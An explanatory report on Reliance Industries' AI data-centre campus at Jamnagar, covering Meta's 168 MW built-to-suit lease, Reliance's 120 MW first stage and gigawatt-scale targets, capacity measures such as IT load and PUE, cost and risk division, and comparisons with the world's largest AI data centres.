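# Reliance Industries' AI data-centre campus at Jamnagar, India

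## Reliance, Jamnagar and how data-centre capacity is measured

On 10 June 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, agreed to lease 168 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity at Jamnagar, in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Reliance Industries will build the capacity within two years. Meta will pay for the energy and water, and has an option to lease more capacity. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Meta (2026) described this one as its first AI-enabled data centre in India. The two-year schedule comes from Reliance's press release of the same day, *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026).

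Besides Meta's building, the Jamnagar campus includes halls that Reliance is building for its own AI business. The projects have different customers, dates and degrees of completion. The companies give the capacity of nearly all of them in megawatts, but a data centre's megawatt figure can have more than one meaning.

### Reliance Industries

Reliance is India's largest private-sector company. In the financial year that ended in March 2026 (FY26), it had revenue of ₹11,75,919 crore ($124.0 billion) and a net profit of $10.1 billion. A crore is 10 million and a lakh is 100,000, so ₹1 lakh crore is ₹1 trillion.

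More than half of the revenue comes from oil. According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026), the record of that year's shareholder meeting, refining and petrochemicals brought in $69.8 billion in FY26. Retail followed with $39.0 billion from 20,160 shops and from online sales. Jio Platforms, the telecom and digital subsidiary, had 524 million users and revenue of $15.5 billion. Media added $3.7 billion, and oil and gas production $2.5 billion. (The parts come to more than the group total, as they usually do in a company whose businesses sell to one another.)

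Jio Platforms earned $8.0 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on sales of $15.5 billion, while refining and petrochemicals earned $6.4 billion on sales more than four times as large. Across the group, Reliance spent $15.2 billion on capital projects in FY26, so a data-centre building programme of several billion dollars would be a large expense, but the company is used to spending on that scale.

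Meta, the new tenant at Jamnagar, already has a stake in Jio Platforms, one of Reliance's main subsidiaries, in which it invested $5.7 billion in 2020. Reliance keeps its AI business in another subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, which it announced in 2025.

### What already stands at Jamnagar

The refinery complex is at Motikhavdi, a village in Jamnagar district on the southern side of the Gulf of Kutch, in an arid region with much scrubland. Jamnagar Manufacturing Division (2021), the part of Reliance that runs the site, described its history in an application to India's environment ministry. The first refinery opened in 1999 with a capacity of 18 million tonnes of crude oil a year. Reliance later expanded it to 33 million tonnes and built a second refinery next to it. Since 2011, the complex has been able to process 68.2 million tonnes a year.

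Reliance Industries' *Refining & Marketing* gives Jamnagar's refining capacity as about 1.4 million barrels a day and describes it as the largest single-site refinery in the world. The company also claims the world's highest score, 21.1, on the industry's complexity index, which rises with the amount of equipment a refinery has for turning crude into more valuable products. There are petrochemical plants next to the refinery.

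Much of what surrounds the refineries would be useful to any large new industrial project. Offshore moorings and jetties serve ships up to the largest class of crude tanker, and two more jetties handle heavy equipment for new plants. The complex uses desalinated seawater because fresh water is scarce in the region. In 2021, Reliance also owned barren land next to the complex and proposed to build 2,000 acres of new chemical plants.

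In 2021 Reliance told the ministry that its own power plants on the site supplied all the power and steam the complex used. Much of their fuel starts as petroleum coke, or petcoke, the solid, carbon-rich residue left at the end of refining. *End-to-end digital enablement of petcoke gasification complex* (Panda and Sastri, 2026), an account from inside the company, describes how petcoke is turned into gas. The plant mills the petcoke to a fine powder, mixes it with water and pumps the slurry into a gasifier, where it reacts with nearly pure oxygen at around 1,500°C to form a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen. After cleaning to remove sulphur compounds and carbon dioxide, some of this gas is used to make hydrogen for the refinery and some is burned to raise steam and generate power. The gasification plant meets roughly 70% of total fuel demand, according to Refining India (2026), the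 magazine that published the article.

Reliance Industries reports in *Natural Capital*, a chapter of its annual report, that the Jamnagar complex, which used to be electrically isolated, has connected to the national transmission system and begun to import power. This connection may matter more to the data centres than the refinery's own power plants do, because Meta and Reliance have both promised renewable electricity for the leased building, and power from petcoke is not renewable. The existing plants are still good evidence that Reliance can keep a very large site running day and night.

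In its 2021 application, Reliance sought permission for projects that included a 3,000 MW power plant fuelled by gas or liquid fuel. Because this was a proposal, the 3,000 MW does not count towards Jamnagar's existing capacity.

The newest part of the site is a 5,000-acre complex that manufactures clean-energy equipment. By June 2026 its solar lines were running and had made nearly 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of panels. Reliance expected to start operating the first phase of a battery factory there before the end of the year. The solar farm that Reliance intends to use to power the data centres is separate from these factories. It is in Kutch, across the gulf, and in June the transmission line from there to Jamnagar was still under construction.

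### Megawatts, IT load and PUE

A megawatt is a million watts. It measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity, whereas a megawatt-hour measures the energy used over time. Data-centre companies prefer megawatts to floor area or number of machines because power and cooling usually limit how many computers a building can hold. Megawatts do not measure how much computing those machines do, so a hall with newer chips can do far more work than an older hall with the same power capacity.

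The electricity entering a data centre goes to two kinds of use. Most of it reaches the computers, along with the storage and networking equipment, and engineers call this part the IT load. The rest drives pumps, fans and chillers, runs the lights, or disappears as heat in transformers and in the battery systems that protect the computers from interruptions. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

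PUE = total site power ÷ IT load

A site with a PUE of 1.0 would have no overhead. At 1.3, every 100 MW of computing needs another 30 MW for cooling and losses.

Suppose that Meta's 168 MW is IT load, and that the building has a PUE of 1.3. The site then needs 168 × 1.3, or about 218 MW, at the meter. If 168 MW is instead the total for the site, the computers get 168 ÷ 1.3, or about 129 MW. The 1.3 is only an illustration, and the answer moves with it:

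| Assumed PUE | Power at the meter, if 168 MW is IT load | Power for computers, if 168 MW is the site total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 202 MW | 140 MW |
| 1.3 | 218 MW | 129 MW |
| 1.5 | 252 MW | 112 MW |

Meta and Reliance Industries both give the capacity as 168 MW without stating whether they mean IT load or total facility power. IT load is more likely, because data-centre landlords generally let space by the kilowatt of IT load, which is what a tenant can use, but this is a guess. At a PUE of 1.3, the two readings differ by 39 MW of computers, enough for a sizeable data centre.

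Operators normally report PUE as an average over a year, but the electrical connection has to cope with the hottest afternoon, when the cooling plant works hardest. Capacity is the maximum power a site can draw. A site that drew 218 MW continuously would use about 1.9 million megawatt-hours in a year, but a real one will use less, because the tenant fills the halls gradually and the computers seldom all run at full power at once.

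### Who pays for what

One company rarely pays all the costs of a data centre unless it owns the site. These costs include the land, the building, the electrical equipment (a substation, transformers, batteries and usually backup generators), the cooling system, the computers, and electricity for as long as the site runs. In an AI data centre, the chips are usually the most expensive item, costing far more than the building.

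A company that wants computing capacity can own its data centre, rent a hall that a landlord has already finished, or sign a built-to-suit lease, under which the landlord builds to one tenant's specification and the tenant then rents the result. Contracts vary, but the costs normally fall like this:

| | Owning | Leasing a finished hall | Built-to-suit lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | User | Landlord | Landlord |
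| Electrical plant and cooling | User | Landlord | Landlord, to the tenant's design |
| Computers and chips | User | Tenant | Tenant |
| Electricity | User | Tenant | Tenant |
| When the user commits | Before construction | At or near completion | Before construction |

The two kinds of lease look alike on the bill and differ mostly in who takes the risk. A landlord who builds a hall before finding tenants may be left with an empty one. The tenant can move in quickly but must accept somebody else's design, which is awkward for AI work because the newest chips need unusually dense power and cooling. Under a built-to-suit lease, the landlord has a customer before the heavy spending starts and can often borrow against the future rent. The tenant gets the building it wants without paying for construction up front, but it has to wait and depends on the landlord to finish on time.

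Meta's arrangement at Jamnagar is of this last kind, and ThePrint's *Meta, Reliance team up to build 168 MW AI data centre* (2026) reported that Meta will not own the infrastructure. The data centre may start operating up to two years after the lease is signed.

Some form of leasing will probably account for much of India's data-centre growth. Hyperscalers are the companies that run computing on the largest scale, such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The property consultancy JLL expects them to build nearly 30% of the country's new capacity for themselves, or 1.4 GW by 2029, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). Other builders would supply the rest.

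### India's installed capacity

India had about 375 MW of data-centre capacity in 2020 and around 1,500 MW by 2025, according to government figures in Digital India's *Data centre capacity in the country has increased*. The newest official figure is 1.57 GW as of August 2026, from a factsheet covered in the news agency IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). Capacity has grown fourfold in about six years, but officials still put data centres at less than 1% of India's installed power capacity, as reported in Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* (2026).

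The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said in August that private companies have done most of the data-centre building in India. It added that the central government pays no subsidy for setting up data centres and that companies choose their own locations (NBM&CW, *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW*).

Meta's 168 MW is a little under 11% of that national total, provided that both figures use the same measure. Industry counts of capacity differ from the government's and from one another. Energetica India's *India’s Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026) is unusual in stating its measure, and gives 1.7 GW of live IT capacity. IT load can never exceed total site power, so a difference of measure cannot explain why this figure is higher than the official one. The two counts must cover different buildings or different dates.

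The property consultancies' figures are further apart. For the middle of 2026, JLL counts 1.6 GW across India, while Cushman & Wakefield counts 1,789 MW in the seven largest markets alone, according to IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). JLL has the industry adding 85 MW in the first half of the year, and Cushman & Wakefield has it adding 178 MW. JLL reports a vacancy rate of 2.8%, while Cushman & Wakefield reports 14.9% for colocation data centres, which rent space to other companies. Any of these totals gives a sense of scale, but none is precise enough to support an argument that depends on a difference of 50 MW.

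Cushman & Wakefield counts 1,789 MW across 147 data centres, an average of about 12 MW each. The building that Reliance has agreed to build for Meta would have about fourteen times that average capacity.

In the August statement that Indian Infrastructure reported, the government listed Jamnagar with Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Delhi as one of India's main data-centre locations. The listing is weak evidence that this refinery district has working capacity, because two months earlier Reliance Industries had told its shareholders that the first 120 MW of its AI campus there would enter service by the end of 2026.

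## The plan for a gigawatt-scale campus

The 120 MW due by the end of 2026 is the first stage of a much larger campus, which Reliance has described publicly since August 2024. Its executives have variously spoken of "gigawatt-scale" data centres, 1 GW with room to expand, and "multi-gigawatt" construction, while the press has mostly used a figure of 3 GW. No Reliance executive seems to have said when a full gigawatt will be running.

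### Announcements in 2024 and 2025

Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, introduced the idea without a timetable at the company's annual shareholder meeting on 29 August 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, he said that Reliance planned gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar, powered entirely by its own green energy. He also wanted India to have the world's lowest cost of inference (running a trained AI model to answer requests).

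Ambani gave a more exact figure in October 2024, when he spoke with the head of Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips. He said Reliance was building infrastructure for 1 GW at Jamnagar and could expand it to several gigawatts on the same site. Entrepreneur India's *Reliance to Build World’s Largest Data Centre in Jamnagar* (2025) reported the remark the following January.

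On 2 January 2025, at an event for the refinery's 25th anniversary, Ambani's son Akash, a Reliance director, promised AI infrastructure at Jamnagar within 24 months, according to The Tribune's *Reliance to develop AI infrastructure in Jamnagar in record 24 months*. That gives Reliance until the start of January 2027. He named no capacity, so it is unclear whether a single working hall would meet the promise or whether it requires a gigawatt. The pace is fast but not unheard of. The research group Epoch AI tracks large sites from satellite images and permits, and its *AI data centers* describes the largest as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

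The 3 GW figure came about three weeks later from Bloomberg, which attributed it to people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the details were not public. Climateer Investing's *Billionaire Ambani is Building World’s Biggest Data Center* (2025) and Hum Urdu's *Billionaire Ambani plans world’s biggest data centre in India* (2025) both reposted the passage. Reliance does not appear to have confirmed the number. Its executives have kept to "gigawatt-scale" and "multi-gigawatt", which could also describe a 2 GW campus.

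Other outlets dropped Bloomberg's caveats. McKay's *Reliance to Build Massive 3GW Data Center in India* presented the 3 GW as Reliance's plan. Data Center Dynamics' *Ambani claims to be building world's largest data center in Gujarat, India* attributed the "largest" claim to Ambani and said further details were unknown. TechRadar's *India's richest person wants to build the world's largest data center* gave 2027 as the opening date, perhaps by combining Bloomberg's figure with Akash Ambani's deadline. The phrase "3 GW by 2027" probably combines an anonymous estimate with a promise that didn't specify a size.

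Bloomberg also put the cost at $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Capacity Media's *Ambani's Reliance plan $30bn largest data centre in the world*. That is roughly $7 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, which might pay for buildings, electrical plant and cooling but probably not most of the chips. A weaker source, AI Spectrum India's *Reliance Industries unveils $15 billion AI infrastructure investment in Gujarat*, says Reliance would spend up to $15 billion on 1 GW, use about a quarter of the capacity itself and rent the rest to international cloud companies. The two estimates may cover different things.

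At the next shareholder meeting, on 29 August 2025, Mukesh Ambani said that work on the gigawatt-scale centres had already begun and that Reliance would deliver them in phases as India's needs grew. In the same speech, reported in The Week's *Technology takes centre stage, Mukesh Ambani-led Reliance plots massive AI push*, he gave the job to the new subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence. Building in phases is normal for a campus of this size. Customers can move into the early halls while the builder works on later ones, and the builder can stop if demand falls short. Ambani's statement that "work has already begun" does not show how much of the gigawatt Reliance was building.

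### The ₹10 lakh crore plan

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Ambani announced that Jio and Reliance would invest ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $110 billion) in AI over seven years starting in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *India’s Reliance to pump $110bn into AI infrastructure*. He said Reliance had started building multi-gigawatt data centres at Jamnagar and that more than 120 MW would come online in the second half of 2026.

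Jamnagar is only part of this plan. Business Today's *Mukesh Ambani Announces ₹10 Lakh Crore AI Investment, Sovereign Compute Plan* (2026) also lists up to 10 GW of green energy in Kutch and Andhra Pradesh, a state on India's east coast, and a nationwide "edge" network of smaller computing installations close to users. Press accounts of the speech give no separate sum for Jamnagar. Even a 3 GW campus costing $30 billion, the top of Bloomberg's range, would use just over a quarter of the money. The rest could go to chips, power plants, the edge network or other campuses, such as the one Reliance plans at Visakhapatnam.

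₹10 lakh crore spread evenly over seven years is about $15.7 billion a year, slightly more than the group's capital spending in FY26. Reliance would have to double its capital spending, cut back elsewhere, or count projects it had already planned towards the total. Some double counting seems likely, since the company was developing the Kutch solar project well before the summit.

*Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet* puts Reliance's spending on telecoms infrastructure since Jio's launch at more than $50 billion, less than half of the new pledge. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a projection by the consulting firm Deloitte that the Asia-Pacific region will attract about $800 billion of data-centre investment by 2030. If Reliance spread its spending evenly, it would have spent about $78 billion by then, nearly a tenth of that total, although some of the money would go on solar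 farms and batteries, which Deloitte may not count.

Ambani described the ₹10 lakh crore as patient capital and denied that it was speculative. Because the summit pledge is not a contract, however, Reliance can spend more slowly or redefine what counts as AI infrastructure without owing anyone compensation. The pledge is useful evidence of Reliance's intent, but a poor basis for estimating how many megawatts Jamnagar will have in any given year.

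On 19 June 2026, Akash Ambani told shareholders that Reliance would commission the first 120 MW (bring it into working service) by the end of the year, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). That is consistent with the "second half of 2026" timing given in February, but it allows Reliance to use all of that period.

### The promise of cheap inference

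Ambani's 2024 aim for the campus, the world's lowest inference cost, has also changed. In June 2026 Akash Ambani promised to make AI "dramatically more affordable" for every Indian by the end of the decade, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance Intelligence to make AI dramatically more affordable in India by 2030*. The later promise adds a deadline but no longer involves beating the rest of the world. Neither promise included a price per request or any other number that an outsider could check.

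Both Ambanis compare the project with Jio, which entered the mobile market in 2016 with months of free data followed by low prices. The broker Bernstein estimates that Indian mobile-data prices fell by 95% between 2016 and 2019, according to *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet*. Jio's pricing is good evidence that Reliance will accept years of thin returns to win a market.

Low prices do not necessarily mean low costs, because a company can charge customers little by accepting losses. Reliance may have cheap land and, once the Kutch solar farm is connected, cheap daytime electricity. But it buys its chips, usually the largest expense, from Nvidia, as many of its competitors do. To have the lowest inference cost in the world, Reliance would need to pay less for chips than much larger buyers, keep them busier, or save enough on its other expenses.

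### Targets, contracts and construction

A company can announce capacity long before it has a customer, a building or a power supply, so the table sorts the main figures by how far each had progressed in June 2026, when Reliance held its most recent annual shareholder meeting.

| Figure | Who gave it, and when | Deadline | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg, January 2025 | None from Reliance | Unconfirmed report |
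| 1 GW, expandable | Mukesh Ambani, October 2024 | None | Target |
| ₹10 lakh crore, all sites | Mukesh Ambani, February 2026 | About 2032 | Spending target |
| 168 MW | Meta and Reliance, June 2026 | Within two years | Contract |
| 120 MW | Mukesh Ambani, February 2026; Akash Ambani, June 2026 | End of 2026 | Under construction, by Reliance's account |

No part of the campus was operating at that point, because the 120 MW planned as the first stage had not yet entered service.

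The contract and the construction project total 288 MW, if they do not overlap and both figures measure the same thing. That is 29% of a gigawatt and just under 10% of 3 GW. The rest of the campus was still a target. Ambani said in February that construction had begun on "multi gigawatt" data centres, but that could be true even if only the foundations of one hall had been laid.

Meta has an option to lease more capacity, which could turn some of the target into contracted capacity. The option binds only Reliance until Meta exercises it, and neither company has published how much capacity it covers.

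### Comparison with the world's largest sites

In January 2025, a 3 GW data centre would have been far larger than any in operation. TechRadar compared it with a 600 MW Microsoft site at Boydton, Virginia. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest operating data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated that the largest operating site was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was second, with about 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a running summary of the same research, ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

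Reliance's one-gigawatt campus would be among the largest in the world if it were running now. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, Jamnagar would rank third, behind Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. If it refers to the whole site's power, about 714 MW would be left for the computers, assuming a peak PUE of about 1.4, as Epoch does for operators other than hyperscalers. Jamnagar would then rank fourth, also behind OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which has 824 MW for its computers.

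The same ambiguity affects the claim that a 3 GW campus would be the world's largest. The largest project Epoch expects to be completed is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. A Jamnagar campus with 3 GW of IT power would be much larger. With 3 GW of total power and a PUE of 1.4, it would have about 2,140 MW of IT power, slightly less than Fairwater. Bloomberg's text, as reposted, does not specify the measure.

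The stages with dates are much smaller. The first 120 MW is about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Meta's 168 MW is close to the average of 159 MW of IT power across the 99 sites that Epoch covers, which total 15.7 GW. What Reliance has so far contracted or started is therefore ordinary in size for AI data centres worldwide, and exceptional mainly in comparison with other data centres in India.

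### Independent evidence of construction

Nearly all the public evidence that Reliance is building comes from Reliance. Epoch AI could provide satellite confirmation, since it includes a planned site only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Its written summary mentions two sites in Malaysia and none in India. This is only weak evidence against construction at Jamnagar, because the summary names only a few of the 99 sites Epoch includes, and Epoch estimated in September that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

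Industry directories report less progress than the speeches, either because their compilers are more sceptical or because they update more slowly. Baxtel's *Reliance*, an undated entry, lists Jamnagar as "Planned", with the land secured. It repeats the figure of $20 billion to $30 billion from press reports, which suggests that nobody at Baxtel had inspected the site. Data Center Map, another directory, moved Meta's building to "Announced" in June 2026, as would be expected in the month of the agreement.

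National figures give some reason for caution. *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*, from the property consultancy Knight Frank, counts 322.4 MW under construction in India and more than 8 GW committed or planned, about 25 times as much. Much of that may eventually go ahead, but planned capacity in India is usually some way from being built.

If Knight Frank's count of 322.4 MW of capacity under construction in India included Reliance's 120 MW, Jamnagar accounted for more than a third of the total. If it did not, the consultancy either did not know about the work or did not think it far enough along to count. Knight Frank does name Jamnagar, along with Visakhapatnam, as a new growth corridor attracting institutional interest.

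### The case for Jamnagar

In the June press release on Meta's building, Reliance Industries explained the choice of location by citing renewable energy, water, the submarine cable landing stations on India's west coast, Jio's fibre network, and Reliance's own ability to deliver. The energy and water depend on projects elsewhere in Gujarat and on desalination.

Land may be Jamnagar's simplest advantage. A gigawatt campus needs space for substations and cooling plant as well as computer halls, and Reliance already owned barren land beside the refinery in 2021. It can add halls without buying out neighbours, which would be much harder in Mumbai, India's leading data-centre market.

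The company's record as a builder is also an asset, though it is stronger in some fields than in others. Reliance built two of the world's largest refineries on this site and then a national telecoms network. Its clean-energy factories next door have grown more slowly than the company suggested they would. In August 2025, when the solar plant had made its first 200 MW of panels, Anant Ambani, another of the chairman's sons, said it would reach 10 GW a year in the coming quarters. Ten months later, it had made nearly 1 GW in total. Factories often start slowly, however, and he set no firm date.

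Reliance already has some experience with data centres. Digital Connexion, its joint venture with the investor Brookfield and the data-centre company Digital Realty, opened its first site, in Chennai, in January 2024. That experience is relevant, but a campus of a gigawatt or more is a different undertaking, especially in its electrical supply and cooling.

Reliance's claims about connectivity need the most qualification. In its press release, the company cites "proximity" to the landing stations but gives no distance. Most of India's western cables come ashore at Mumbai, nearly 500 km from Jamnagar in a straight line, and a land route has to go around the Gulf of Khambhat. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so if the fibre route were 900 km long, a signal would take 4.5 milliseconds each way, or 9 for the round trip.

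A 9-millisecond delay is trivial for most AI work, because a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer and a training run exchanges most of its data inside the building. The delay matters more for ordinary cloud services that must keep computers at two sites synchronised, since it recurs with each exchange between them. Distance also raises the cost of laying the separate fibre routes that a large campus needs to stay connected if one cable is cut. Jio's existing network should help with this. Meta also plans to pair the site with Project Waterworth, its own long-distance subsea cable, but its announcement does not include a landing point in Gujarat.

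Some of the attractions apply to India as a whole. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Taps Reliance for First India AI Data Center*, the government has offered tax exemptions until 2047 to foreign cloud providers that serve overseas customers from Indian data centres. This helps explain why more foreign companies want capacity in India, but it doesn't favour Jamnagar, since they could claim the same exemption in Mumbai or Chennai.

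The 2026 Gulf conflict may also have improved India's position. Drone strikes hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the Middle East, according to headlines that ran beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ambani Vows $110 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure in India*. Companies that had considered the Gulf states for a large data centre now have a reason to look further east. Neither Meta nor Reliance mentioned the conflict when they announced their agreement in June.

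## Meta's lease of 168 MW

Meta's building is the most firmly committed part of the Jamnagar campus because Meta, an outside customer, has agreed to pay for it. If the two-year delivery period runs from the announcement on 10 June 2026, Reliance has until 10 June 2028 to deliver. Reliance describes the project as Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India, and Meta calls the 168 MW a "first phase".

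Reliance will design and build the data centre, manage the utilities, supply renewable power, connect the site to its own networks and provide "fully managed operational services". Meta will pay rent and the full cost of energy and water. The companies have not explained how they will divide the operating duties. A tenant like Meta normally controls its own servers and software, while the landlord's staff look after the power, cooling and security.

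"Delivered" could also mean that Reliance hands over an empty building with working power and cooling. Meta would then need time to install and test its computers, so they might not be in use until some months after Reliance meets its deadline.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has published the rent, the length of the lease, the size of the expansion option or the type of chips Meta will install. TechRepublic noted at the time that they also had not disclosed the total value of the agreement or the AI workloads planned for the site.

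On a quarterly results call on 30 October 2026, Reliance's finance chief, V. Srikanth, said the company's new capital spending over the next 12 months would include its own halls and a project for "one of the hyperscalers". He said the hyperscaler would pay for the GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while Reliance would build the infrastructure and provide the electricity and telecom (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026).

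Srikanth did not name the customer or give any sums. Meta is the most likely customer, since the division he described matches the June agreement, but Google also has plans at Jamnagar. He said that Reliance "will build" the infrastructure, which gives little idea of how much work it had done by then.

### An estimate of each side's spending

With no published price, the best available guide to Reliance's share is Bloomberg's estimate for the whole campus, which works out at about $7 million to $10 million per megawatt. For 168 MW, it gives:

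168 × $7 million ≈ $1.2 billion

168 × $10 million ≈ $1.7 billion

Meta's share is harder to estimate, because the cost depends on which chips it buys and when. The table uses an assumed range of $20 million to $40 million per megawatt for chips, servers and the network inside the building, set well above the building's cost per megawatt. The electricity line assumes that the 168 MW is IT load, that every machine runs at full power all year, that the PUE is 1.3 and that electricity costs ₹5 per kilowatt-hour.

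| Item | Who pays first | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, electrical plant and cooling | Reliance | $7–10 million per MW | $1.2–1.7 billion |
| Chips, servers and internal network | Meta | $20–40 million per MW | $3.4–6.7 billion |
| Electricity | Meta | 1.9 million MWh a year at ₹5 per kWh | About $100 million a year |

On these figures, Reliance would put up between 15% and 33% of the initial investment. Its share would be spread over two years and would be a modest part of its capital budget, which reached $15.2 billion in FY26. Meta could also easily afford its share. It expects capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Quartz, so even $6.7 billion of equipment would be about 5% of one year's budget.

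The estimate could be wrong because Bloomberg's figure may have covered things that Meta's building doesn't need, or left out things that it does. A less reliable press report of $15 billion for 1 GW would raise Reliance's share to $2.5 billion, but Meta's chips would probably still cost more than Reliance's building.

### How the lease divides the risk

Meta will repay Reliance for the building through its rent, at a pace that depends on the length of the lease. If the building costs $1.68 billion and Reliance wants to recover all of it from Meta with a 10% annual return, the rent would be about $443 million a year on a five-year lease, $273 million on a ten-year lease and $221 million on a fifteen-year lease. These figures exclude the site's running costs.

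A landlord might accept a lower rent on a short lease and count on renewing it or finding another tenant. If Reliance did this, it would risk finding no replacement when Meta left, because another AI company might need more power in each rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) or a different cooling system. The length of the lease, which has not been published, therefore matters nearly as much to Reliance as the rent.

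Reliance also takes most of the construction risk, unless the contract lets it pass higher costs on to Meta. But a delay could hurt Meta more than Reliance. If Meta had already bought $5 billion of computers and expected to use them for five years, the computers would lose about $500 million in value during a six-month delay. Meta can limit the loss by ordering the computers later or sending them to another site. Contracts of this kind often include compensation for late delivery, but neither company has said whether this one does.

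The energy terms protect Reliance from changes in the price of power. They also weaken its financial incentive to save electricity, because Meta pays for whatever the cooling plant uses. If the PUE were 1.5 instead of 1.3, the site would draw another 34 MW at full load, and Meta's electricity bill would rise by about $15 million a year at ₹5 per kilowatt-hour. A sensible tenant would ask for a ceiling on PUE and, because Reliance will be both its landlord and its electricity supplier, a formula for the power price.

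Meta bears the risk that its chips will age quickly or that demand for its AI products will be lower than expected. These risks affect Reliance only indirectly, through Meta's decision on whether to renew or expand its lease.

### Indian users and global computing

Reliance Industries says the data centre will serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business and its AI computing needs. Meta puts more emphasis on bringing its products closer to Indian users, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said the site would help the company expand its AI infrastructure globally.

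Indian users get a shorter delay from servers in Jamnagar than from servers abroad. Delhi is about 1,000 km from Jamnagar in a straight line, 4,000 km from Singapore and 12,000 km from the US state of Virginia. At the speed of light in glass, the round trips take at least 10, 40 and 120 milliseconds respectively. Actual times are longer because cables bend and pass through equipment.

Such delays matter little for a chatbot's written answers. People might notice a delay of a tenth of a second in a spoken conversation with an AI assistant, where pauses sound unnatural, or in an app that makes several requests in sequence before showing a page. Meta's core business involves choosing posts and advertisements each time somebody opens Facebook or Instagram. Nearby computers speed up that work, but moving it from Singapore to Jamnagar would help only slightly.

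A model can be trained far from its users. Meta could send the data to Jamnagar in advance, train there for weeks and then copy the finished model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transmit in about 80 seconds.

At 168 MW, the site is probably too small for Meta's largest training runs. Its capacity is less than a fifth of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis. It would be ample for training smaller models, adapting existing ones or serving a very large number of users.

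Meta may well do several of these things at Jamnagar. Indian demand falls at night, so a building that served only Indians would have idle chips at 2 a.m., when it is mid-afternoon in New York. Meta could use them for training or for requests from other countries that can tolerate the delay, and it has a strong reason to because the chips are expensive.

### Project Waterworth

Project Waterworth, which Meta describes as the longest undersea cable system in the world, is meant to provide the international bandwidth that global use requires. Tech Times' *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* (2026) presents the cable, the data centre and an enterprise-AI joint venture with Reliance as three layers of one Indian strategy.

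With its own cable, Meta would have capacity it didn't need to rent from telecom companies, and some control over when to upgrade it. The cable would also provide another route if a different one failed. It would not make signals travel faster, so a user in America would still wait longer for an answer from Jamnagar than from a nearby data centre.

Waterworth is probably useful but not essential to the Jamnagar site. Traffic between the building and Indian users would travel mainly over land, on networks such as Jio's. Meta could send overseas traffic through existing cables from India's west coast. Waterworth would matter more if Meta exercised its option and Jamnagar became a large centre for users outside India. Even then, Meta would need a land connection from wherever the cable comes ashore.

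### Meta and Reliance since 2020

The lease makes Meta a tenant of Reliance, extending a partnership that began in 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, bought a stake in Jio Platforms for $5.7 billion. Jio carries much of India's mobile internet traffic, and its customers already used Meta's apps heavily at the time.

In 2025 Reliance and Meta formed a joint venture to build AI products for Indian businesses using Llama, Meta's family of openly available AI models. They committed ₹8.55 billion, 70% from Reliance and 30% from Meta, according to Quartz (which mistakenly describes Llama as Reliance's). TechRepublic gives the total as $100 million, but the rupee has since weakened, and at the exchange rate in Reliance's FY26 accounts the total is about $90 million.

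The joint venture is far smaller than the other two transactions. Meta's part of it was worth about $30 million, roughly 0.5% of what Meta invested in Jio. Based on the estimate above, Meta could spend as much on equipment for Jamnagar as it did on its Jio shares.

The venture might still bring some business to the campus. Mukesh Ambani told shareholders in June that Reliance Intelligence would host its services inside India and let customers move their AI systems elsewhere. It would presumably host the services on Reliance's own computers. Nothing in the June statements suggests that the venture will use Meta's building.

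Reliance Industries, the parent company, names itself as the developer, so Meta's stake in Jio Platforms does not make it a part-owner of the data centre it is leasing. The rent would go to Reliance's shareholders generally, unless the group assigned the project to a subsidiary. Jio could still earn money by providing the site's network connections, which would slightly benefit its shareholders, including Meta.

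The long relationship probably made the deal easier to negotiate. It may also make outsiders wonder whether Meta is paying a market rent. There is no evidence that it isn't, but investors cannot check without knowing the terms.

### India's tax exemption

Reliance said in its press release that the partnership fitted the Indian government's priorities, including a long-term framework to attract foreign investment in AI infrastructure. The central measure is the tax exemption for foreign cloud providers, introduced in the February 2026 budget. The government's Press Information Bureau explained the exemption in *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

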